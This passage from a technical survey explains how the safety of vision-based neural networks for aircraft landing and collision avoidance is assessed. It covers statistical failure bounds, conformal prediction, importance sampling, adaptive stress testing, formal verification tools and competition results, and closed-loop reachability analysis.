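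Wrongly assuming independence causes even larger errors in later calculations. If the aircraft is in danger only when the detector misses 30 frames in a row, raising 1 in 100,000 to the 30th power gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰, but the lowest probability the 500 approaches can support is 6 in 1,000.

Most real cases lie between full dependence and none. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

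n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two frames of the same approach. With ρ at only 0.1, the 300,000 frames are worth about 4,900 independent ones. A test without errors gives engineers no way to estimate ρ, so they should count approaches unless they have other evidence.

Approaches can also depend on one another. If all 500 were to the same ten pads, the test contains only ten trials of how the detector performs at a new pad. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.26, so even with no failures at those ten, the detector could still fail at about a quarter of all pads. Another thousand flights to the same ten would not lower that figure.

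A requirement can define what counts as a trial before testing begins. One requirement in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* is that once a runway detector is accurate, it must stay accurate for ten time steps with a probability above 99%. Each run of ten steps is one trial, but testers would still need to take the runs from separate approaches.

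### Statistical guarantees for learned models

Bensalem and colleagues define a network's generalisation error as

G = Σ O(x) × [N(x) ≠ f(x)]

N(x) is the network's answer to input x, f(x) is the correct answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. O(x), the operational profile, is the probability of meeting x in service. G, the quantity a safety engineer wants, is therefore the probability that the network fails on a randomly chosen input from service.

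A generalisation bound limits G using results on a finite set of images. One kind uses only the test results, which avoids the VC dimension. With n independent test images and a probability δ that the bound fails,

G ≤ test error + √[ ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n ]

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points. This bound works for a network of any size and any number of test errors, but it is poorly suited to rare failures. Reducing the margin to 1 in 100,000 would take 15 billion images, while the zero-failure bound reaches 1 in 100,000 with 300,000 images.

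Conformal prediction widens a network's answer so that it contains the truth a stated share of the time. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to the box that a detector draws around a runway. Engineers run the trained detector on a separate calibration set of labelled images. For each side of the box, they measure how far the prediction falls short of the true edge and choose a margin that covers nearly all of these shortfalls. In service, the software moves each side of every new box outwards by the margin for that side.

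The method allows each of the four sides a 2.5% risk to keep the total at 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the margin for the left side is the 976th smallest shortfall on that side. Margins can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's width and height. Fractional margins grow with the runway as the aircraft approaches. Too wide a margin would make the crop less useful, so under the paper's new score a detection counts only if the widened box contains the whole runway and still overlaps it closely.

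The guarantee is an average over all images, so a 10% risk could come entirely from approaches in low sun, where the box might fail every time. It also covers only the runways that the detector found, since there is no box to widen when it misses one. As with the zero-failure bound, the number of images needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the target risk. With four sides of the box to cover, 1,000 calibration images cannot support a total risk below about 0.4%, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take about 400,000 images.

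All these guarantees assume that test and service conditions match. Conformal prediction requires the images to be exchangeable, which means that reordering the combined calibration and service images would not change their joint probability. Frames from a few test flights are not exchangeable with frames from a new flight in different weather.

If tests support a failure rate of p, but a share u of landings happens in conditions the tests didn't cover, the failure rate in service could be as high as p + u. With p at 1 in 100,000 and u at 1 in 1,000, that upper bound is about 1 in 1,000. Extending the tests to the uncovered conditions, or refusing to land in them, would lower the bound, while more testing in the conditions already covered would hardly change it.

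### Importance sampling

The National Research Council committee expected simulation to run "literally millions of scenarios" as a statistical basis for judging safety. A million independent runs without a failure support an upper limit of 3 in a million on the probability of failure per run, but engineers learn little from most of those runs because they are ordinary landings. Importance sampling runs more of the scenarios where failures are likely, then corrects the estimated failure probability for that oversampling.

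Let p(x) now be the probability of meeting conditions x in service, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in those conditions and 0 if it does not. Engineers draw n test cases from a different distribution, q(x), and estimate the failure probability as

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)

The ratio p ÷ q gives a failure less weight if its conditions were more common in the test than they are in service. The method works only if q assigns a nonzero probability to every condition in which the system could fail.

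Suppose low sun affects 1 approach in 1,000. Engineers simulate 500 approaches in low sun and 500 in ordinary light, and the detector fails on 20 of the first group and none of the second. Each low-sun run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 4 in 100,000. Plain sampling would take 25,000 runs on average to produce one failure.

However, 500 clean runs in ordinary light are consistent with a failure rate in that light as high as 6 in 1,000, which is 150 times the estimate. Importance sampling gives a precise figure for the failures that engineers knew where to look for, but they still have to bound the rate of other failures by counting ordinary runs.

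Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, automated the choice of which conditions to test. They tested a runway-detection neural network developed at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, using images from the X-Plane simulator. They varied the approach angle from 1° to 7° and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted each missed runway as a failure. Their model of normal service assigned the highest probability to angles near 3° and short distances.

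After each round of tests, their program fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at untested points and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then chose three new points to test: one where the prediction was most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the region of likely failures.

After 333 rounds, or 999 images, the detector had failed 571 times. Weighting the results by how likely each condition was in service gave an estimated failure probability of 0.0058 per image. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of images. The estimate comes from applying the fitted model to a fine grid of angles and distances, so it depends on the model being accurate between the tested points. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within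 1% of the correct values.

The 0.0058 estimate is less certain than that accuracy suggests. Moss and colleagues stress that it depends heavily on the assumed model of service, in which approach angles have a standard deviation of 0.5°. If the detector failed only above 4.5°, increasing that deviation to 0.6° would raise the failure probability from about 0.14% to 0.62%. The study also varied only two conditions, leaving weather, time of day and differences between airports for later work. An air taxi's 9° descent is outside the tested range. Even so, 571 examples of failure are far more useful than six to engineers improving a detector. The researchers reported that the method was already supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

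### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures happen only after a sequence of events, such as three gusts in a particular order. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high reward. Here the program controls the surroundings instead of the aircraft, choosing a disturbance at each time step.

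Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows.

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | log p(x given s), for disturbance x chosen in state s |
| The run ends in failure | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without failure | −d, where d measures how far the system was from failing |

The penalty guides early attempts towards near misses. With a large enough bonus, the program first learns to cause a failure and then searches for a more likely way to cause it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of all the disturbances, so the most likely path to failure earns the highest reward.

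Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. They took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of US radar data, choosing ones likely to lead to a near collision. The program ran 2,000 simulations from each starting position and could vary how the pilots flew when they had no advisory to follow. It counted a failure when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

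The search found such failures in 18 of the 100 encounters, while plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to an advisory, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three systems received conflicting messages and issued advisories to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

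The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the program then searched for ways to cause a failure, so the 18% is not a collision rate. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the study tested the avoidance logic but not perception.

NASA has turned the method into an open-source package called *AdaStress*. Engineers use its black-box interface to connect a simulator that hides its internal state, and its grey-box interface for one that reveals more. With the black-box interface, the search can choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, as Lee and colleagues did, and replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. Brat reports that GE has built AdaStress into its own testing tools and lists General Atomics and the FAA among the other users.

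Researchers have also applied adaptive stress testing to other aircraft software. Moss, Lee and colleagues used it on trajectory predictions in flight management systems and found more failures, and more likely ones, than with their comparison methods (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, 2020). Guo, Brittain and Wei used it on a learned system that keeps aircraft apart (*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, 2023). Lipkis, Lee and colleagues used it on a version of ACAS X designed for small drones, and got significantly better results when they replaced the method's original search algorithm with a neural network (*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*).

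*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) reports two weaknesses in the original method that matter for a safety claim. The method tends to return many versions of the same failure, and it cannot give a valid failure probability. For one near collision, Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure describes one exact sequence of disturbances and leaves out all the similar sequences that would also lead to failure, so reading it as the risk of collision would be a serious mistake.

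Lipkis and Agogino address this by training a network that leads the system towards failure from any starting position, then using importance sampling around the paths it finds. They tried this on a toy problem in which gusts push a small aircraft sideways as it lands. The true failure probability was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would need more than a trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million further simulations, their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

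That is impressive for so rare an event, but the errors tend to make the system look safer than it is. Lipkis and Agogino found that an incompletely trained search consistently underestimates the probability of failure because it has missed some of the ways to fail. They suggest using plain sampling to set a separate upper limit. Ten million plain runs without a failure would give a limit of 3 in 10 million, almost a million times higher than their estimate. To claim the lower figure, an engineer needs good reason to believe the search missed nothing important.

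*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites two newer methods, both from 2025, intended to improve the sampling. One generates failures with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and the other adapts its importance sampling to the system's current state. Both are general methods, and neither gives a failure rate for an aircraft's camera system.

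### From the simulator to the aircraft

A failure found in simulation proves that the simulated system can break its requirement. Engineers can replay the failure, find its cause and decide whether to change the design. The failure proves the same about the real aircraft only if the simulator is accurate in the details that caused it. For example, a detector might miss a runway in X-Plane because the simulator draws the shadows badly, but still detect the real runway.

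A search that finds no failure proves much less. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the program found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. The 3/p rule doesn't apply to such a search, because the rule needs independent trials drawn from service conditions, and the search deliberately departs from them.

Moss and colleagues propose checking a simulator by flying a representative set of their safe test points and comparing the detector's outputs with the simulated ones. The set should include points where the simulator predicts failure, because agreement on easy landings would be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. A safety pilot could fly many of these points while the detector runs without controlling the aircraft.

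*FalconWing* (2025) describes a small comparison of this kind, using a lightweight indoor aeroplane. The researchers made ten real landing attempts using a camera and a learned controller, then repeated each in their simulator from the same starting state. The simulated aircraft landed successfully all ten times, on average 0.37 metres from the centreline. Matching the starting states is good practice because it removes one explanation for any difference. But even perfect agreement on ten landings would be consistent with disagreement on up to 26% of others.

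*RTK-Vision PPO for Autonomous Micro UAV Recovery on an Airborne Carrier* (September 2026) compares kinds of failure as well as success rates. In the study, a small drone uses satellite positioning and a camera to land on a larger drone in flight. It failed in nine of 2,000 simulated attempts (0.45%), which supports a true simulated failure rate below about 0.8%. Plain sampling was enough at that rate. The researchers studied the nine failures together with their observations from outdoor trials and identified three causes. Sometimes the camera detected the landing marker too late, and the drone relied on outdated satellite positions. Sometimes the drone tilted beyond 7°, which interrupted the landing until time ran out. In other cases, a lasting position error of more than 5 centimetres left the drone hovering at the edge of the permitted zone.

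Engineers can look for causes like these in flight data without waiting for a complete failure. They can measure how late the marker appears, how often the tilt exceeds 7° and how long position errors last, then correct the simulator if its figures differ. The overall failure rate is much harder to check, because directly confirming a simulated rate of 1 in 100,000 landings would take 300,000 real landings without a failure. For rarer failures, the safety claim has to depend on the simulator's accuracy in conditions that test pilots may never meet.

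## Proving properties of the neural network

A frozen network is a formula with known parameters, so engineers can try to prove properties that hold even for inputs nobody has collected. Verification tools now find such proofs in seconds for small networks with a few numerical inputs. For camera images, the tools mostly prove that very small changes to one image cannot change the network's output, which is much less than a landing system needs.

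### Stating what to prove

A verification problem consists of a network N, a set I of inputs and a set U of unsafe outputs. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, write the condition to prove as

{ N(x) : x in I } ∩ U = ∅

The condition is that no input in I gives an output in U. If it is false, a tool can show this with a counterexample, an input in I whose output is unsafe. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

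When the inputs are distances and speeds, engineers can write I as a range for each one. They can't do this for a camera, because nobody can define the set of all runway images. Instead they usually take one labelled image x₀ and let I contain every image that differs from it by at most ε at each pixel:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel independently become up to two grey levels lighter or darker. The property to prove is local robustness. For a classifier, which picks the class with the highest score, this means that the correct class c scores highest for every x in I: N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other class j.

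An estimate of position may change a little, so the property becomes |N(x) − N(x₀)| ≤ τ, where τ is the allowed change. If the estimate for x₀ has an error of e, the estimate for every input in the set has an error of at most e + τ. The earlier error budget allowed the network to misplace the runway's near corners by 1.4 pixels at 1,000 metres. If the network misplaces a corner by 0.5 pixels in x₀, a proof with τ = 0.9 shows that the error for that corner stays within the limit across the set.

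Terminology varies here. Cofer calls the response to small disturbances "stability" and reserves "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain.

### A network with two neurons

This network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6.

Interval arithmetic tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a range for y of −0.5 to 1, which extends above 0.6, so the result is inconclusive. For y to reach 1, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't record that both neurons receive the same x.

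Splitting the input range at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, settles the question.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, so at most 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | Exactly 0.5 |

So y never exceeds 0.5 and the property holds. The split works because x stays a symbol in the algebra, so the two x terms in the second row cancel. Plain interval arithmetic on that row would still give a range from 0 to 1.

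### How the tools search

Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou are constraint solvers that search for a counterexample. In the two-neuron network, x is never negative, so the first neuron passes it on unchanged. The solver looks for an x and a second neuron's output h that satisfy h = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x − h > 0.6. It begins by ignoring the ReLU condition and might try x = 1 and h = 0. This violates the condition, because h should be 0.5, so the solver tries to repair the values. If repairs keep failing, it checks the neuron's two states separately. x − h is at most 0.5 when the neuron is off and exactly 0.5 when it is on, so there is no counterexample.

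Mixed-integer programming hands the same choice to a general-purpose optimiser. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the second neuron is off or on:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 0.5, h ≤ 0.5a, h ≤ x − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a)

Setting a to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces h to equal x − 0.5. The optimiser maximises x − h and returns 0.5.

Bound propagation avoids the choice by replacing each undecided neuron with straight lines that enclose it. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is never less than αz. Applying this to the second neuron gives

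y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 1 it is 0.5, which proves the property without splitting. Tools find good slopes through many small adjustments, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. Other tools carry geometric shapes through the network instead of lines.

In a larger network, these approximations add up over many neurons and the bounds may become too loose. Branch and bound then splits the problem by dividing an input's range or fixing one neuron as on or off, and calculates new bounds for each part. It sets aside the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in the latest annual competition combined this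 method with linear bounds calculated on graphics processors.

A tool is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. For ReLU networks, constraint solving and mixed-integer programming are complete. Branch and bound is also complete if it can keep splitting until every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, and then solve each part exactly. A single pass of bound propagation is sound but incomplete, so a property it fails to prove may still be true.

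Complete verification can take a lot of computation, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Dividing the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in an 8-megapixel image would give 2 to the power of 8 million, so tools for images usually split neurons instead.

Better software is unlikely to remove this growth altogether. One competition benchmark turns logic puzzles with true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and no known algorithm does that. Useful networks may still be much easier to verify than the worst case.

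### Collision avoidance

The usual benchmark for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that uses a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes to choose its actions. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter all 45 would fit in less than 3 megabytes.

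The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Because the inputs and outputs have clear meanings, a specification is easy to write. For example, if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

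Reluplex's developers wrote ten such properties. Checking one property on one network originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved the property in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that the network breaks the property for some input in the stated range. Engineers still have to judge whether an aircraft could reach the state that input describes and how dangerous that would be.

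Cofer summarises a different aviation study, which he published with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev in 2023. They used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as expected. They also found an unintended manoeuvre, in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

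These tools are useful for finding counterexamples at the edge of a range. Random tests almost never choose a distance exactly equal to the minimum, whereas a verifier includes the endpoints automatically. Ordinary simulation could easily miss a fault that extends only a few metres beyond the minimum.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues point out, however, that checking a network's outputs doesn't account for the aircraft's motion, so a correct advisory at one moment doesn't establish that the aircraft stays clear.

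### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool from a team led from the University of Illinois, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers wrong. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

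These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problems most relevant to aircraft and cameras.

| Network | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
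| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers with two-valued parameters | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove, and the number of undecided neurons matters more. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each. Another benchmark contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

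The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result is suspect because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

The object detector is the closest match to a runway detector, but its images are only 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one box to identify the same object with enough confidence. As Ladner and colleagues describe the property, it does not limit how far the box may move, and a landing system would need such a limit.

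Finding a failure is easier than proving there are none when a network takes large images as input. A Collins Aerospace benchmark uses a network with 1.2 million input values, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of the benchmark's properties, so the benchmark is not evidence that they could prove a true property for inputs of that size.

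Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, with up to 1,000 seconds allowed for each of 10,000 test images. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly and was provably robust on 66.0%. Verification ran out of time on another 6.6%. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design was correct on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. A pad detector might do better, because these images are difficult and have ten possible classes, but a developer would have to show that it does at a much higher resolution.

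### Locating a runway's corners

*Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to landing. It analysed segmentation networks that run on an autonomous aircraft and classify the pixels of an image to locate key points. Other software uses these points to estimate the aircraft's pose. The paper showed that verification tools can analyse the conditions in which such networks operate safely. Three of its six authors worked at Boeing.

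Their method checks each key point separately, much as a tool would check a classifier. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) does the same for estimating the pose of objects in general. For example, suppose a network scores every pixel as a possible left corner and picks the one with the highest score. The property to prove is that the chosen pixel stays inside a small window around the true corner.

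Checking each corner separately can make the resulting pose bound unnecessarily loose. Suppose tools prove that each near corner stays within 1.4 pixels of its true position at 1,000 metres, which meets the sideways limit in the earlier budget. Those bounds still allow the corners to move in opposite directions and change the runway's apparent width by 2.8 pixels. A distance estimate based on that width could then be wrong by about 70 metres.

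A change in lighting might shift both corners the same way and barely affect the width. Only a joint check can account for this. If the network outputs corner coordinates as numbers, engineers can use the tool to bound the difference between the two corner errors. Proving that this difference stays within one pixel would limit the distance error to about 25 metres. This proof is harder, but it is worth attempting because the aircraft depends on its pose rather than on each corner separately.

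### Fog, glare and camera movement

A serious objection to local robustness is that independent changes to pixels look nothing like the effects of weather. Making ε larger doesn't help. Covering a uniform brightness change of 0.1 requires an ε of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. The set then includes images in which every pixel of a painted marking is 0.1 darker and every pixel of the pavement is 0.1 lighter. Any marking less than 0.2 brighter than the pavement could disappear, so no correct detector could pass the robustness check.

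Engineers can instead describe the change with a few numbers. For brightness b and contrast c, each pixel becomes

xᵢ = c × x₀ᵢ + b

They add this formula to the front of the network as an extra layer. The combined network has only two inputs, b and c, however many pixels the image has. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so another layer clips each one with ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). The two-neuron network above has the same form and clips x at 0.5.

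Engineers can handle blur in a similar way. If x₁ is a blurred copy of x₀, the images (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ run from sharp to blurred as t goes from 0 to 1. The images in between are mixtures of the two, so engineers may need several copies with different amounts of blur to approximate a real lens.

In fog, each pixel combines light from the scene with light scattered by the fog:

xᵢ = tᵢ × x₀ᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) × A

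Here A is the brightness of the fog and tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets through. If tᵢ were the same everywhere, this would be another change of brightness and contrast. But tᵢ falls exponentially with distance, so fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end. Engineers therefore need the distance to each point in the image, and the tool must enclose the exponential curve between straight lines.

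To model glare, engineers can let every pixel in a patch take any value from 0 to 1 while the other pixels stay fixed, then repeat the proof for each position of the patch. This is cautious because the proof covers many patterns that sunlight would never produce.

Camera movement is harder because it shifts edges from one pixel to the next. One competition benchmark gives each pixel a range, from its lowest to its highest value during a small movement, and treats the pixels as varying independently within those ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements were only around 10 micrometres or 0.00025°. Covering one metre along a straight line in steps of 20 micrometres would take 50,000 proofs, and an approaching aircraft can move along three axes and rotate about all three.

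A generative network, which produces an image from a few numbers, can cover larger movements. One benchmark joins such a network to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems in the benchmark.

This is probably the most promising way to state a useful property over many images at once, because engineers can write the input set in metres and degrees. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If it never produces an image of a wet taxiway, the proof provides no evidence about one. Engineers therefore have to test the generator against real images, which brings back the problem of incomplete data.

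### Images outside the proof

A proof around one test image does not necessarily cover a different image, even one of the same scene. Suppose two photographs from a stationary camera differ at each pixel by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one grey level. Across 8 million pixels, every difference would stay within five grey levels only about 1% of the time, and within six about 98% of the time. The proof would therefore need an ε of about 6/255 to cover the next photograph, even if neither the aircraft nor the light had changed.

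When a network has only a few numerical inputs, engineers can avoid this problem by proving the property over the inputs' whole permitted range. For some simple systems, Cofer also suggests rounding each input to a value in the training data. The network then receives only inputs that engineers have already checked, but its answers are coarser.

He also suggests limiting how fast the output can change between training points. If the largest error at the checked points is e, the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and every input in service lies within a distance r of a checked point, then the error in service is at most e + L × r. This assumes that the correct answer changes little over the same distance. For images, nobody knows r, because no one can list all the images the camera might deliver.

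Proofs about the inputs near an image can still strengthen a statistical test. If they succeed on images from 300 independent approaches, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that they would succeed on at least 99% of similar approaches. Each successful trial then rules out failures on nearby inputs as well as on the image itself. The number of trials needed stays the same, so this use of proof doesn't remove the limits on testing.

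### From the formula to the aircraft's computer

Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth instead of no tolerance, the number of answers marked wrong rose from 7 to 58, excluding SobolBox, a tool whose claimed proofs are unsound by design. Many of these properties must therefore have been extremely close to failing.

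For 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed reference version of the software. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it received full points, but the result didn't count against another tool that claimed a proof. This is fair for a competition, but an aircraft developer needs a stricter rule because the property has to hold on the aircraft's onboard computer.

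The simplest remedy is to leave a margin, as Valot and colleagues did for their helicopter network. In the two-neuron example, the proof gives y ≤ 0.5 and the requirement is y ≤ 0.6, so the output of the aircraft's copy could differ by up to 0.1 and still comply. But the proof carries over to the copy only if engineers have a limit on the difference for every input in the set, not just for sampled ones.

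PyRAT, a French verifier, is designed to account for rounding on ordinary processors. The competition's new format for writing properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows one property to refer to several networks, so engineers could write a property requiring that a trained network and its converted copy never differ by more than ε. Ordinary software checks would still have to show that the compiled program performs the arithmetic the verifier assumed.

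The verifier may also contain mistakes. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they aren't all false proofs. The competition checks for false proofs by including problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Running several independent verifiers on the same property would catch some mistakes, but not ones they share. A stronger check is to have the verifier write out its proof in steps that a much simpler program can confirm, so that engineers have to trust only the simpler program. Researchers have begun to produce such proofs, and the competition's organisers want to require them eventually.

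## Verifying the camera, the network and the aircraft as one system

A good result on single images does not settle whether an aircraft is safe, because in the closed loop some errors disappear within a few images while others persist or grow. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe a taxiing benchmark that illustrates the difference. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and updates its steering once a second. A small network estimates p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the heading error in degrees. The controller then sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

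−0.74p − 0.44θ

Suppose the aircraft is on the line, pointing straight ahead, and the network's position estimate is off by 1 metre for a single update. The resulting command turns the nose by about 0.74°. Later commands turn it back, and the aircraft never gets more than about 11 centimetres from the line. If every estimate is off by the same metre, the aircraft settles 1 metre from the line. With a constant heading error of 5°, it settles 3 metres from the line, taxiing straight ahead, because the steering angle is zero only where 0.74p cancels 0.44 × 5.

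Errors can also build up. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divided the taxiway into five bands and checked how often TaxiNet chose the right one. It was right for 84% of images from the centre band but only 25% and 36% from the two outermost bands. An error that moves the aircraft outwards therefore makes further errors more likely.

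### The missing model of the camera

One step of the closed loop takes the aircraft from state s to state s′:

s′ = f(s, u(N(c(s, e))))

The camera c turns the state s and the surroundings e, such as light and weather, into an image. The network N turns the image into an estimate, the controller u turns the estimate into a command, and f describes how the aircraft moves. Engineers have formulas for f, u and N, but not for c.

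With a formula for c, engineers could use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states, calculate every state the aircraft could reach in one step under any permitted surroundings, and repeat. The aircraft is safe if none of these reachable sets contains an unsafe state. Tools can rarely calculate the sets exactly, so they enclose each one in a simpler shape, such as a box. This is sound, but the excess width grows with each step. If each step makes the box 10% too wide, after 20 steps it is almost seven times as wide as it should be, and it may include an unsafe state that the aircraft could never reach.

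Researchers therefore replace the camera, or the camera and network together, with a mathematical stand-in that they can analyse, called a perception abstraction. The resulting guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as the stand-in matches what the camera and network do.

### Calculating the image from geometry

Engineers know the shape of a runway or a painted marking, so they can calculate where it will appear in an image. Suppose the simulated camera from the earlier pixel budget, with a focal length of 887 pixels, is pointing straight along a 45-metre-wide runway from 1,000 metres away. If the aircraft is within 5 metres of the centreline, the near left corner appears between 15.5 and 24.4 pixels left of the image centre. Repeating this for every corner gives a range of images for a range of positions. A network verifier can then bound the network's commands for those images,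 and the equations of motion give the next range of positions.

NNLander-VeriF, a verification framework that Santa Cruz and Shoukry published in 2022, applies geometric modelling to aircraft landing. Geng, Li and colleagues write in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) that such methods work well in structured settings like runway landing but struggle in unstructured ones. A geometric model has formulas for features like runway edges but not for objects such as a suitcase on a landing pad.

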